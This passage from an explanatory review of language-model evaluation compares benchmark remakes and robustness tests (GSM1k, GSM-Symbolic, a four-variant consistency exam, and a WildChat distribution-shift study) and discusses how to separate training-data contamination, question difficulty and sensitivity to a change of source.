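With equal contamination, a model with a = 50% would lose 10 points, and a model with a = 95% would lose only 1. Zhang and colleagues also lean towards ability as the explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting and they think it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

GSM1k also can't detect training on thousands of similar word problems, because that training raises a model's scores on both sets. Each model's two scores could therefore be close despite the unequal task training that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

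The remake is also less useful for models released since. GPT-4o's 93% already left little room for improvement in 2024. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it too.

### New names and numbers in old problems

Templates are an easier way to get new questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks, and added rules that keep each problem solvable. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-problem test. The reasoning stays the same, so this is a narrower and more artificial change than the one in GSM1k.

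Accuracy still varied between versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Changing the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. For 21 of 25 models, accuracy was higher on the original problems than it typically was on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues offer contamination as one explanation.

GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of the problems. In one original problem, the task is to find the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute falls after ten minutes. One added clause cuts the price again after 25 minutes, and a second gives a discount on bills over $10. A separate set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

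| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-trained | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

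The original score is a poor guide to the harder versions, at least for the two GPT-4o models. Both scored 95% on the original problems, but their scores are 16 points apart when the problems have two added clauses. Similar scores near the top of an easy test can hide differences on longer problems. We can't tell from the published results whether scores on the original and changed problems follow a line across models in general, because the results repeat the same scores for different versions of a model. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-trained version scored 61% and 74% on the original problems, but both are listed at exactly 74.6% on the problems with new names and numbers.

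*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, questions whether the basic drop is real and uses GSM-Symbolic as its example of an evaluation that needs better statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact when comparing it with the 50 new scores, but the original score comes from only 100 problems. Mathstral 7B scored 80% on those problems, with a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is larger than its six-point drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues stand by their own assumptions but concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the blog post's assumptions.

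The agreement among 21 models is weaker support than it seems, because every model answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than the average version, nearly all the models would score lower on the new versions. The new problems also have somewhat more three-digit answers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues found that two of the models add numbers of that size almost perfectly. The statistical objection matters much less for the longer problems and those with irrelevant clauses, where some models lost 40 points or more.

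### Right once and right every time

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a newer test measures more than their average accuracy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models 544 new prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with a starting prompt and three close variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic.

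Each model answered every prompt six times. Single-try accuracy is the average share of correct answers. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If c of the six answers to a prompt are correct, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all correct is

C(c,4) / C(6,4),

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Kelly and colleagues multiply this chance across the four prompts. With five correct answers out of six it is 5/15, so a single wrong answer among a family's 24 lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%.

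| Model | One try | One prompt, four times | Four prompts, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

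The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter score. This gap is not a drop under distribution shift, because both scores come from the same answers to the same prompts. It depends on how a model's errors are spread. A model with 97.8% accuracy could have any of these scores:

- 70%, if every answer has an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong (0.978¹⁶)
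- 91.5%, if it always fails the same 2.2% of prompts and these are scattered among the families (0.978⁴)
- 97.8%, if the prompts it always fails make up whole families

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4%, and most of its errors are repeated failures on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall from 100% comes from prompts that a model never gets right, and the other half comes from prompts that it gets right only sometimes.

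Single-try accuracy ranks the 18 models in almost the same order as the stricter score, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. Some of this agreement is expected, because a model with more correct answers will usually have more complete sets of them. The agreement is therefore little evidence that accuracy on one source of text predicts accuracy on another.

The variants come closer to a test of shift. As groups, the starting prompts and the variants were about equally hard, differing by at most 4.5 points for the top 12 models. But individual variants could be much harder than other prompts in the same family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were few failures on the other three prompts. Kelly and colleagues had checked by hand that all four prompts had the same logic, but something about that variant is difficult for models from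 several developers.

Memorised patterns explain about 8% of the wrong answers, in which the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed. Errors in visual perception explain 73%. Much of the gap therefore comes from errors in interpreting pictures rather than in handling new text.

Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model uses. Gemini 4 Carbon's stricter score rose from 63.1% to 80.5% with more reasoning. It rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following prompts, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Comparisons of current models under distribution shift should therefore fix the reasoning setting, because the effect of changing it could be mistaken for robustness.

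All these scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a panel of earlier models failed it at least once, much as BOSS's creators looked for datasets on which models did badly. Most of the 18 models came out after the prompts were finished, so the prompts were not selected using their failures, but the selection may still favour weaknesses they share with earlier models.

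### Prompts from later months and other users

None of these tests involves the questions that people send to a chat model in ordinary use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* uses WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers kept 479,000 English opening prompts with their answers, and compared models in three steps:

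1. They divided the prompts by time, by type of user and by place. User types depend on how early people joined and how many prompts they sent per day, and the nine places include California, Paris and Tokyo.
2. For each of 192 pairings, they fine-tuned one model on prompts from one group and a second, the "oracle", on prompts from the group that would supply the test. Most training sets had 10,000 examples. The base models were Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3 8B.
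3. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, which neither had trained on, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie.

The study covers 81 ID models (27 training sets for each of three base models) and 57,600 test prompts. Its total of 4.68 million training prompts includes many repeats, because it counts a prompt once for each pairing and base model that uses it.

The researchers measured the shift mainly with MAUVE, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers, sorts the lists into clusters, and compares how often the two groups of prompts fall into each cluster. A score near 1 means the groups are alike, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap.

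| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | ID model lost | ID model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of all prompts | 0.96 | – | – |
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Another type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Another place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The reported average loss of 73% is the mean of the three loss rates. It does not mean that answer quality fell by 73%, because answers that were slightly worse every time would lose every comparison.

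Over time, the prompts drifted further from the training data, and the in-distribution (ID) models lost more often. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. Of the three kinds of shift, a change of user type is the smallest as measured by MAUVE but has nearly the highest loss rate, so MAUVE alone is a poor guide to how much a model's performance will drop.

Part of the reason is probably the oracle's training data. For a later month, the oracle trains on a random sample of everything up to and including that month, so if the test comes from the eighth period, only about an eighth of the oracle's examples do. But for user types and places, all of its examples come from the target group. Heavy users also tend to reuse templates, so near-copies of test prompts could be in the oracle's training data, even though the researchers removed identical prompts. Places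 may also differ in language, since at least one of the supposedly English prompts from Paris is in French.

The study doesn't show whether ID performance predicts OOD performance, because it reports no score for the models on new prompts from their own group. The loss rates can't replace that score, since each pairing has its own oracle and test. Plotting the relationship would require scoring all 81 models against the same opponent, both on prompts like their training data and on shifted ones. Even then, the plot would mostly show the effect of the fine-tuning data, because there are only three base models, all fine-tuned in the same way.

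### Separating contamination, difficulty and sensitivity

When a model scores lower on a new test than on an old one, the old questions may have been in its training data, the new ones may be harder, or the model may do worse on questions from a new source. A change in the mix of questions can also make a test harder, even if every question is familiar. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) reweighted the existing questions in four benchmarks. Scores changed by up to 10%, and models moved up to five places in a ranking of 14.

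Three sets of questions can separate the causes better than two. The design would follow SquadShifts, which has new questions on Wikipedia and on other sources, but every new passage and question would have to be written after the models' training ended. A hypothetical result shows how this works.

| | Old Wikipedia questions | New Wikipedia questions | New Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 92% | 87% | 78% |
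| People | 94% | 93% | 91% |

The model scores five points lower on the new Wikipedia questions than on the old ones, and people score one point lower. The four-point difference suggests contamination or some other fitting to the old test. From the new Wikipedia questions to the Reddit questions, the model loses nine points and people lose two, which leaves seven points attributable to the model's sensitivity to the change of source.

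Subtracting the human loss assumes that the same things are hard for people and for models, which isn't always true. In Humanity's First Exam, people were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following, while the models showed the opposite order. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. Testing models that can't have seen any of the questions would therefore be a useful addition. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, whose training data are older than GSM8K, but GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its scores are almost useless for comparing the difficulty of the two sets.

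Researchers can also check for contamination by testing models whose training ended at different times on questions from every month of several years. If each model's accuracy falls on questions written just after its own training ended, contamination or outdated knowledge is a likely cause, because harder questions would lower all the models' accuracy in the same month. Questions that need no recent facts, such as math or programming problems, help rule out outdated knowledge. A developer can test for contamination more directly by training two copies of a model and including the old test in the training data of only one.

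In the user-prompt study, both models answer the same prompts, so harder prompts alone can't explain why the ID model loses. Most pairs of tests lack this control, which makes the study useful for studying sensitivity. Researchers could do the same for question answering by training matched models on different sources and testing every model on new questions from each source.
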